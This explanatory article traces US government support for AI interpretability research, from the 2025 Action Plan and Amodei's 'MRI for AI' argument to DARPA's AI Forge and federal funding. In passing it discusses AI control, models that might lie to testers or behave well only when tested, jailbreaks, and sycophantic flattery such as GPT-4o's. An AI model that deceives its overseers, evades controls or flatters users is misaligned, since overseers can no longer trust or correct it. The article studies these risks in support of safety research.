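# US government backing for AI interpretability research

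## What the 2025 Action Plan asked for

Interpretability is the study of why an AI model behaves as it does, in terms that people can understand and check. This is hard because nobody writes the rules that a modern model follows. To make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, developers adjust billions of numbers until the model's output improves. These numbers have no labels, so an engineer can see all of them and still not know why the model gave one answer rather than another.

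On 23 July 2025 the White House made this problem part of national AI policy when it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies under three "pillars". The official site, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists fifteen sections under the pillar "Accelerate AI Innovation". The tenth, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", has one paragraph and three bullet points. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains the wording.

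The 2025 Action Plan says that the inner workings of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems are poorly understood. Technologists know in general how language models work, it says, but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes it hard to predict what a particular system will do, and therefore hard to use advanced AI in defence, national security and other work "where lives are at stake". The plan concludes that the country will get more out of AI in those settings "if we make fundamental breakthroughs on these research problems".

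They then recommended three actions:

- DARPA, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF, should launch a technology development programme to advance interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness.
- The next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which is to guide federal investment in AI research, should give priority to "fundamental advancements" in the same fields.
- The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, together with CAISI, NSF and academic partners, should coordinate an "AI hackathon initiative". Researchers from American universities would test AI systems "for transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

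The Action Plan names a lead agency within the recommendation itself only for the DARPA programme. Elsewhere, it names the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that also wrote the Action Plan, as the lead for the Strategic Plan. It lists five federal bodies for the hackathon but no leader. The hackathon is also a different kind of activity, because participants would test existing systems for faults, and "transparency" is the only item on their list close to interpretability. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, described the hackathons as open invitations to outsiders.

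DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. NSF, the National Science Foundation, is the main federal funder of university computer science. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late September 2026 President Trump signed an order that renamed AI "super intelligence", as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, and NIST now calls the centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super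 Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Its work has remained evaluation through both changes. NIST lists voluntary agreements with developers, tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and assessments of foreign systems. The list includes no research into how models work internally. The closest item is a search for backdoors (hidden triggers for malicious behaviour) in adversaries' systems.

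### Interpretability, control and robustness

The Action Plan does not define the three terms in the heading, but the committee's staff briefly defined interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as ensuring that they remain in human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China. The definition of robustness is narrower than the technical one, in which adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly on inputs designed to make it fail, whoever designed them. "Control" has a less fixed meaning. Safety researchers often use it for precautions that would keep a model from doing damage even if the model were working against its operators, but officials also use it for human authority over AI in general.

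Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a language model two hundred field reports and asks whether a neighbouring army is preparing to attack. The model answers that an attack is likely, but the army is on a routine exercise.

An interpretability researcher would ask what happened inside the model to produce that answer. One alarming phrase may have outweighed everything else, or the analyst's questions may have revealed what he expected to hear, and the model's answer followed his expectation more than the reports. A control researcher could leave the cause open and ask what the answer could lead to: whether an officer or a second model had to check it, and whether the model had permission to send alerts on its own. A robustness researcher would look for a sentence that the other side had planted in the reports to cause the mistake, then test whether the same trick worked again.

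Succeeding at one of these does not mean succeeding at the others. Engineers can harden a model against planted sentences without knowing how those sentences affect it, and an officer can catch a false alarm without knowing what caused it. Even a complete explanation of the cause does not by itself stop an alert from going out. So when a federal agency announces money for "interpretability, control and robustness", very little of it may go to interpretability.

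### The older "explainable AI"

DARPA had already worked on a related problem. From about 2017 to 2021 it ran a programme called Explainable AI, in which research teams built machine-learning systems that could explain their outputs to users, so that users could judge when to trust the systems. Many systems of that period sorted things into categories, and a typical explanation was a heat map showing which parts of a photograph had counted most towards the label "truck".

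Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, distinguished that aim from his own field's in an interview with Lawfare, using an athlete's swing as an example. An interpretation covers details such as the position of the foot, the knee that gave way a little, and the muscle fibres that were short of glucose. An explanation is an account that makes sense to people, and it need not be causally correct.

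Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal computations, and not only in its inputs and outputs. A researcher might look for the internal activity that corresponds to "the user expects an attack", suppress it, and see whether the model's threat assessment changes. If it does, that is evidence that the activity was a cause of the assessment.

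A heat map over the analyst's two hundred reports would show which words had mattered. It would not show what the model did with them, and so could not tell an honest misreading from an answer that flattered the analyst. Language models have also made the older goal strangely easy to meet. Anyone can ask a chatbot for its reasons and get a fluent paragraph in return. The difficulty now is to find out whether the paragraph is true, and a method that aims at explanations users find helpful does not settle that. (How far mechanistic methods can settle it today is a separate question.)

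The Action Plan's wording covers both kinds of work, since a heat map partly explains why a model produced a specific output. But its references to "inner workings" and to breakthroughs still to come point to the mechanistic branch, and at least one informed reader, the podcast host Nathan Labenz, interpreted it that way.

### Neither a law nor a budget

The plan lists its three bullet points under "Recommended Policy Actions", and they are only recommendations. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, stressed on the plan's release that its proposals "are just that — proposals". Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who drafted most of the document, told Statecraft in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave soon after leaving the government, that the plan contains no "shalls" and is a "should" type of document. He had looked for steps that agencies could take with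 their existing legal authority and funding.

New money would have needed an appropriation, a vote of Congress that lets an agency spend. OSTP cannot supply one, and by Ball's account it controls no budget and cannot give agencies orders. Even a president's budget is only a request. At a House hearing in January 2026, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said the administration had kept its *proposed* funding for AI research steady while trying to shrink the budget elsewhere (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). At the same hearing, Representative Haley Stevens complained that the fiscal 2026 budget took $325 million from NIST, CAISI's parent body.

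Some parts of the plan got stronger backing. On the day of its release, President Trump signed three executive orders, which covered permits for data centres, exports of American AI and ideological bias in the models that the government buys. None of them dealt with interpretability. Ball also told Statecraft that agencies carry out only the provisions of executive orders that have deadlines. The plan's three interpretability actions have no deadlines either.

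The recommendations had some prior agreement from the agencies. Ball sent each group of bullet points to the agencies it named and negotiated the wording with them for about two and a half months. He said that no agency's leadership was surprised by the result. DARPA and NSF acted in June 2026 with the AI Forge programme, though the plan did not require them to.

Judging by the Action Plan's text alone, the White House was treating interpretability as research. The plan's next section covers evaluations, which test what a model does, and recommends that regulators, over time, explore using them when they apply existing law to AI systems. The plan does not similarly call for officials to use interpretability findings when deciding whether to approve, buy or refuse a model. Its advice on buying language models concerns their objectivity and freedom from bias. The Federation of American Scientists'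 policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* goes further. Besides federal investment and research agreements, it recommends that agencies favour interpretable AI in procurement.

### Why a deregulatory White House included it

CSET lists the plan's official authors as Kratsios; David Sacks, the president's AI adviser; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. Their administration had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI and was suspicious of talk about AI risk. A week after the plan's release, Kratsios said at a think-tank event that fear had driven almost all of the previous administration's AI policy (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025, transcript). He thought the government should evaluate catastrophic risks, but as one task among many rather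 than as the main purpose of its strategy.

Kratsios told the audience that how to measure and evaluate a model was "still an open scientific question", and that the state of the art was to have a biologist ask the model questions and see how it answered. He wanted NIST and CAISI to develop better methods, which companies could then use when deciding whether to deploy a model. Although he has little liking for government rules, he was arguing for government science. His argument was about measuring models from the outside, so it explains the plan's section on evaluations better than the one on interpretability.

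Ball discussed interpretability in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. The host, Labenz, said he would want the problem of models deceiving their users fully solved before he went into combat with an "AI battle buddy". Ball replied that armed forces stood to gain a great deal from language models that merely sort and summarise intelligence. He then called interpretability and control an area of "deep importance for the military". When he used OpenAI's o3, it could infer that he had worked on AI policy at the White House. He did not think anyone understood well whether this changed its answers to his questions about AI policy, so he expected DARPA to invest significantly. An intelligence officer could have the same worry, that a model would skew a threat assessment to please the reader.

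The argument is that the armed forces should use more AI, and will do so if they can predict what it does. This closely matches what Ball told Labenz, that adoption was the theme behind every item in the plan, but the match is weak confirmation because Ball also drafted the published paragraph. He may have had wider reasons too. In a September 2025 interview that Wiblin summarised, Ball favoured measures that reduce catastrophic risk and also make ordinary products more reliable, because people can support them without assuming a particular future. Research into how models work is an obvious candidate. It also puts no duty on any company, so supporting it did not conflict with the White House's deregulatory principles.

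People outside the government had also asked for interpretability research. The administration received more than 10,000 responses when it invited comments on the plan, and CSET lists continued federal research into interpretability among the requests that "made the cut". One submission came from interpretability researchers. In *AI Action Plan RFI*, Bau and colleagues at Goodfire, Transluce and MIT asked, among other things, for NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense to build computing resources specifically for interpretability research. The plan's section on interpretability does not include this. Its section on open models does recommend wider access to computing for researchers in general, and it supports models whose weights (the trained numbers) anyone can download. Academics need such models for interpretability research because they cannot study the inside of a system they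 can use only through a chat window.

Policy specialists mostly welcomed the plan's three interpretability recommendations. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought each would be useful for the security of frontier AI. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan from the defence think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers was glad to see the national security agencies tell developers that they want interpretable systems instead of taking what the market offers. The American Enterprise Institute's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), published five days after the plan, dissented, listing interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that might need a more active federal role. That is hard to reconcile with the plan having a section with interpretability in its heading, unless the gap is that the three recommendations came without funding.

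## The argument for government help

The most prominent argument for government help with interpretability did not ask for funding either. In April 2025, three months before the Action Plan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, reasoned from four premises:

1. People cannot see inside AI models well enough to detect some of their dangers, and for the same reason they cannot use AI for some valuable work.
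2. A reliable "MRI for AI", an examination that finds a model's faults by looking inside it, is likely within 5 to 10 years.
3. Very powerful AI could come sooner than that, in 2026 or 2027.
4. Governments can make it more likely that the examination is ready in time.

### What testers cannot see from outside

Amodei worried most about deception. Training might produce a model that lies or seeks power although nobody intended it, and testers who can only question the model might never find out, because it would lie to them too. He compared this to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The danger was also hard to prove because researchers could not easily see inside models. They had got models to lie in somewhat artificial experiments, but nobody had solid evidence of it in real use, so the debate remained theoretical.

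He also gave more everyday examples. Developers can find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. Lenders also cannot use an opaque model to make mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain.

It is hard to dispute that models are opaque, but less clear that looking inside them is the way to catch their faults. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts gave the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had begun to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals helped to find or fix the problem. Potts, a Stanford linguist who works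 on interpretability himself, wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to. But users can see flattery in a model's answers, and it would be harder to detect faults in a model that behaved well whenever its input looked like a test. Potts expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose.

### The "MRI for AI"

Amodei used "MRI" to mean a check-up with a high chance of finding a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, correct its training and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. He added in a footnote that developers should not train a model directly on the scan's results, or consult them too often during training, because the model could end up scanning well and still have the fault.

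Amodei's optimism came largely from recent work at Anthropic. Most single neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, but researchers had learned to pick out combinations of neurons, called features, that each stand for one recognisable concept. They had also begun to trace how one feature activates another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". The researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so on his figures they had found at most about 3 per cent.

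Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast, counted from the date of the essay, runs from 2030 to 2035. A government that planned around the goal would expect a usable tool three to eight years earlier than one that planned around the forecast.

The following month, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, that more than a decade of mechanistic work had produced roughly nothing and that people should plan on it not succeeding. They argued that a large model is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. The model's numbers fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out nearly everything, including the rare,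 odd cases where danger often lies.

Their list of disappointments is more persuasive than the analogy. Saliency maps, the heat maps of the Explainable AI period, barely changed when researchers set parts of a model to random values, so they probably didn't show what the model had learned. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those neurons did the task less well when its format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, the technique behind Anthropic's 30 million features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent in users' requests.

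Potts answered the argument from complexity by comparing these networks to living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. The networks ought to be easier to understand, Potts argued, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi went further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. These arguments are reasons to keep trying, but not to expect a working scan by 2035.

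However, the case against a complete explanation doesn't fully apply to an MRI. A doctor can find a tumour without accounting for everything in the patient's body, and a scan for lying would not have to account for every output. Hendrycks and Hiscott partly accept this, since they recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop that reads and alters broad patterns of activity across many neurons. This method also involves looking inside the model, so a government that accepted their case might redirect its interpretability funding rather than cut it.

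Part of the field has since moved in a similar direction. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind had turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to narrower work that it could check on current ones. This work may well produce useful partial checks, but the shift counts against Amodei's bet on thorough examination.

### How much time governments could buy

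The premise about powerful AI has held up better. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of progress at the same rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That puts the date at 2027 or 2028, about a year later than his first estimate. When he wrote this, AI models were already writing most of the code at major AI companies.

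In Amodei's 2025 argument, governments can help by giving interpretability research more time. He thought that if export controls kept advanced chips from China, the United States and other democracies could have a lead of one or two years, and could use part of it to get interpretability ready before they built the most powerful systems. If powerful AI were within reach at the end of 2027, waiting two full years would take developers to the end of 2029, still short of his earliest date for a working "MRI" for AI. But he thought each advance in interpretability would help somewhat, even if the MRI wasn't ready in time.

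In a footnote to the essay, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down at all, even within democracies, without truly compelling evidence of danger, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence. This is a bigger difficulty, because researchers need the delay to make interpretability work but may not get the delay until interpretability works well enough to supply the evidence.

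### Disclosure and chips, but no money

Besides the export controls, Amodei wanted a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not ask governments to fund the research, which he saw as a job for companies, academics and independent researchers. He also thought it was too early to make scans compulsory, because the technique was so undeveloped that nobody could say what the law should require.

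The request for disclosure was fairly successful in the states. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), and all three passed. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, as Amodei explained in a later statement. The public may not learn much about interpretability from it, since Anthropic said when endorsing the bill that developers should have to give more detail about their tests. The bills' modest demands probably helped them pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state bills became law when they mirrored what the industry already did, while the most demanding ones failed.

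Congress moved more slowly. In mid-2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that combined transparency with independent safety audits, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years.

Amodei got less than he wanted on chip export controls. In a March 2025 submission for the Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to control the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for sale to China. In July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* objected to the administration's reversal on H20 exports. In June 2026, Amodei was still calling for tighter controls and backing two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, that Congress had yet to pass.

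Anthropic did ask for research money, though not in the essay or its March submission. In late April 2025 the White House invited comments on the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, in which the Action Plan later called for interpretability to be a priority. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, a page from the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 333 responses to the invitation, which closed on 29 May. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025) reported that Anthropic's response called for continued federal research funding, particularly for mechanistic interpretability, and argued that the work should not be "confined to the private sector". In July the company praised the Action Plan for supporting interpretability but regretted that it did not do more to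 require disclosure.

### Researchers who wanted money and access

Interpretability researchers had asked for more from the start. In their March 2025 submission, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues called for dedicated computing, sustained federal funding and a NIST working group on standards for access to models' internal calculations. They complained that most American companies kept those calculations closed. Researchers who wanted to study "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were using the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Bau and colleagues considered OpenAI's reasoning models better, but OpenAI gave outsiders no access to their internal calculations.

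They proposed a compromise in which researchers run experiments on a model's internals within a secure system but cannot copy the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric already worked this way. Two of the authors had an interest in the outcome, since Bau directs the Fabric and Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability company. That is a reason to examine the funding request with some care, though the complaint about access may still be right.

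In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists published a more bureaucratic proposal. Under it, the Strategic Plan would make interpretability a "strategic priority", and the White House budget office would tell agencies to budget for it. DARPA and NSF would include it in their budget requests, and Congress would appropriate the money. Agencies would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Government specialists would help find weaknesses that matter for national security, and the researchers would try to fix them.

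The memo's most ambitious advice is on federal purchasing. Agencies would count the possible weaknesses of a poorly understood system as part of its cost, and so favour better-understood systems. They would first need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the memo concedes is hard at present. Amodei's reason for not making scans compulsory also applies here, though less strongly, because agencies cannot favour more interpretable systems if nobody knows how to measure interpretability.

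### Whether companies would pay for it anyway

Amodei told competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that highly value explanations for decisions. If interpretability does offer that advantage, companies have a reason to fund the research themselves, so the argument for government help has to explain why taxpayers should pay for it.

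In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Caleb Watney (2023), a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, gave a House committee the standard economic argument for government help. He said that companies naturally put less time into a general understanding of how models make decisions than into finding commercial uses for them. Because the public has a strong interest in that understanding, he called this a market failure and suggested an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

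He and Amodei could both be right, because the interpretability research that companies will pay for may not be the kind that the public most needs. A bank will pay for an explanation that satisfies its regulator, but it has much less reason to pay for research into whether a model would deceive its own developer. A company that learned how to detect such deception might keep the method secret if it saw interpretability as a commercial advantage. CNAS (2025) recommended that the government fund research that companies lack commercial incentives to prioritise or publish, and listed interpretability for national security among the areas to support. Armed forces that want to know why a model predicted an attack are a small and unusual market.

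The lack of access to closed models is a good argument for government action but a weaker one for government funding. A grant can pay for a professor's students and computers, but it doesn't give the professor access to a company's model. Unless the company consents or the law requires access, the professor will spend the grant on open models, and some of the findings may not carry over to the most advanced systems. Bau and colleagues asked for access standards as well as funding, and the standards may be more important.

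### From disclosure to compulsory tests

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, and his main example was the threat to cybersecurity from models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was evidence of what a model could do, whereas the "smoking gun" he had expected in 2025 from interpretability concerned a different danger, AI acting on its own.

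He now wanted the government to regulate AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic had already favoured compulsory tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and had asked the government to build up its ability to gather that evidence first.

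The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and have access to the company's most capable models. Anthropic also urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

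Neither the essay nor the framework mentions interpretability. A developer could still describe internal scans when it publishes its testing methods, and an evaluator could ask about them, but nobody would have to run them. The framework does not specify whether evaluators would have access to a model's internal calculations. It suggests government funding for evaluators and for research on biological and cyber defence, but not for interpretability.

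Amodei may have kept to what inspectors can do now, so the omission does not show that he has lost faith in the research. In 2025 he thought it unclear what a law on scans should require, and he may still think so. But the omission leaves the proposal weak on loss of control, since in 2025 he also called it "very obviously unreliable" to look for deception by interacting with a model from outside. Anthropic's framework would give a developer 15 days to report a model that used deception to get round its controls outside a test, if this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. A developer can report only deception that it detects, and Anthropic's framework leaves the method of detection to the developer.

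## What the government has funded since 2025

Since 2025 the federal government has offered some help to researchers who want to study the internals of AI models, but it has not required developers to do so. The government can back a field in four ways: officials can name it as a priority, which costs nothing; an agency can set up a programme; Congress can appropriate money; and the government can get researchers access to models and computing, by paying for it or by persuading companies to share. Officials have mentioned interpretability several times and set up one programme, but little funding can be traced to the field, and it is not yet clear whether its researchers will get access to the internals of the best models.

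### Official priorities

In September 2025 the White House budget office and OSTP told agencies to put AI and quantum computing first among their research priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). An agency could follow that instruction without funding interpretability.

In August 2026, OSTP published a national security technology strategy with fifteen critical areas. One is "AI and autonomy", and its twelve subfields include "interpretability and control", according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*. OSTP said the subfields only illustrate each area, so being listed is little indication of priority. It has promised more detailed strategies for particular technologies.

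The Action Plan asked for interpretability to be a high priority in the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which NITRD says sets out federal research over the next three to five years. OSTP does not appear to have published the plan, a year and a half after comments on it closed. The delay matters because a high ranking in the plan could help officials defend an interpretability budget, and being one item in a list of twelve does little to help them.

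The status of the hackathon, which had no lead agency, is unclear. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an account by the Wilson Center, a think tank, of what agencies had done by 27 August 2026, does not mention it. The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the plan. Agencies had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54 and were still working on nine, and the Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public information. Interpretability research needs both appropriations and the agreement of companies, and the Wilson Center found that agencies did worse where they needed either of these and best where publishing a document was enough.

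### AI Forge

Only one of the plan's three interpretability recommendations, the one addressed to DARPA, has visibly become a programme. It began with a workshop in January 2026, where eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA announced the programme in *AI Forge* (2026) on 1 June and published fifteen "critical AI challenges", five of them under interpretability.

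In *AI Forge* (2026), the report that sets out the challenges, DARPA argues that private industry neglects such problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is the market-failure argument that Watney made to Congress in 2023, applied to the armed forces. DARPA does not expect to pay for the research indefinitely. It wants to reduce the risk until AI companies find the work worth investing in themselves.

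On the same day, DARPA sent universities a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), and gave them three weeks to answer. Each university could submit only one response, which a senior official such as the provost had to approve. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. It had also asked the universities to rank interpretability, control and robustness by interest, but its public summary gives only the number of responses, so it doesn't show how much of the interest was in interpretability.

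Riverside Research, a nonprofit that works on national security, administers the programme's "forum" of universities, companies and agencies. A software company, GovSignals, runs the website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists thirteen government sponsors, eleven of which are military or intelligence bodies. The route to an award, which AI Forge calls a Project Venture, has five main steps:

1. A university joins the forum, and Riverside Research sends members the call for proposals.
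2. The university submits an abstract of up to five pages on one of the challenges, with an estimate of the money and computing it needs.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council invites some of the teams to present their projects at a Pitch Day.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The team works for twelve months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

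Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and robustness has to choose between them before the council sees either proposal. The rule keeps the number of applications down, but it also makes the amount of interpretability research the council considers depend partly on universities' internal politics.

Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and its principal investigators must be citizens or permanent residents. Companies can join as partners if Riverside Research approves. This restriction matters in interpretability because much of the best-known work comes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and smaller organisations such as Goodfire and Transluce. The 129 universities on GovSignals' list include Northeastern, MIT and Berkeley, but not Stanford, where Potts works. Researchers at a university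 outside the forum can still join another university's team.

A year is also a short time for this kind of research. A professor can't responsibly take on a doctoral student with one year of funding, so the awards suit teams that already have the people and tools. Unsuccessful teams can revise their ideas for a later cycle, and the organisers expect a new call about every six months.

Winners should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the work, including developers that contributed nothing to AI Forge. That partly addresses the worry that a company with a good method for detecting deception would keep it secret.

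By 27 August 2026, less than three months after the launch, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed the first cycle as closed to applicants. At about the same time, GovSignals reported no active Project Ventures and no published outcomes. Neither DARPA nor Riverside Research appears to have announced an award since then, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many of the winners, if there are any, work on interpretability.

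By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for the second cycle, with two under interpretability, down from five. Part of the drop is relabelling, because the organisers added a fourth research area, "AI assurance", and moved into it the problem of checking scientific results from AI systems that outperform human experts. GovSignals had promised a schedule for 23 October, and its home page still displayed that promise a month after that date.

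### What the awards are worth

In June DARPA described awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped awards at $1.5 million, which had to cover the university's overhead as well as salaries. Cloud computing is funded separately. GovSignals told applicants to leave it out of their main budget and estimate their needs realistically, with no fixed ceiling.

Neither DARPA nor NSF gave a total budget when they launched the programme, so the following figures are only a rough illustration of its scale. If the council made five awards in each six-month cycle, all at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million, they would total $7.5 million a cycle, or at most $15 million a year, across all the research areas. If that money were divided in proportion to the number of challenges in each area, interpretability would get $5 million a year based on the first cycle's list and about $3.3 million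 based on the second's.

These figures could be too low if later awards are larger, and they leave out the computing. But they could easily be too high. Ten awards a year is a generous reading of DARPA's forecast of "several". Five awards per cycle would also mean that about one in 26 universities on the list would win if they all applied.

In early 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety, a field that includes interpretability but is much wider. The projects received an average of about $370,000 each. An AI Forge team could get four times as much and would have only a year to spend it, so the government is making fewer, larger awards. The Schmidt Sciences round still equals two-thirds of what AI Forge would spend in a year under the illustration.

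Watney had suggested an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost roughly $3 billion. At $15 million a year, AI Forge would take 200 years to spend that much. The federal government spends more on some other AI-related research. According to the Wilson Center, NSF is investing $380 million in a national network of programmable cloud laboratories, where scientists can run experiments remotely. Laboratories need expensive equipment, while interpretability mostly needs people and computing, so there is little reason to expect the two budgets to match. Still, the size of the gap shows that interpretability is a small part of federal AI research.

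### Congress and the NSF budget

Critics often say the administration recommends research while trying to cut the agencies that pay for it. In July 2026, members of Congress questioned Kratsios about cuts. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that he told them overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, even as the government promised $5 billion for the use of AI in science.

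Cuts to NSF's budget could hurt interpretability research more than AI Forge helps it. A one-year Project Venture depends on existing professors, doctoral students and computing clusters, many of which are paid for by ordinary NSF grants. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but in January 2026 Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, about 3 per cent less than the year before.

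Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. NSF submitted its request in April (*FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress*, 2026). In November, Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase for NSF, in contrast to the House (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). OSTP and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, are also waiting, because the bill that funds NSF also funds them (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*).

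The critics are right about what the White House wanted in 2026, but Congress prevented most of the damage. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026), who has spent much of his career making the case for NSF, argues that the same pattern holds over a longer period. He writes that NSF's standing in the executive branch has collapsed, while the appropriations committees have never stopped defending it.

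An appropriation does not guarantee that researchers receive the money on time. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that, unless Congress attaches stronger conditions, the administration could still delay or redirect research funding. NSF could also receive its full budget and spend no more on interpretability than before, and Congress does not appear to have voted any money specifically for the subject. DARPA can pay for AI Forge out of its general research funds, which is how Ball meant the Action Plan's recommendations to work.

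### Access to models and computing

NSF's most direct help for interpretability came in 2024, before the Action Plan, when it awarded $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, Bau's project at Northeastern University. Few university laboratories can afford the hardware to run the largest open models, let alone to record what happens inside them. The Fabric keeps such models running on shared computers. Researchers send it experiments over the internet, and it runs them inside the model and returns the measurements.

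This makes experiments on big models much cheaper. The Fabric includes only models whose weights are already public, so it does not give researchers access to closed ones. Bau and colleagues have proposed extending the arrangement to closed models, which would require the consent of the companies that own them.

The government has also made general-purpose computing easier to get. The National AI Research Resource, led by NSF, pools computing, data and models for researchers, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organisations. NSF says the resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. In September 2026 the agency launched a centre to widen this access (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). Interpretability researchers can benefit from these resources, but they compete for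 them with everyone else who uses AI.

AI Forge promises more, namely "access to frontier-scale compute and models". In its first cycle, this access comes through cloud services, and applicants estimate how many computing or model credits they need. The kind of credit matters a lot for interpretability. With computing credits, a team can run an open model and examine every number inside it. Credits for a company's closed model normally give access only to the model's answers, which are enough for much research on robustness but not for mechanistic work.

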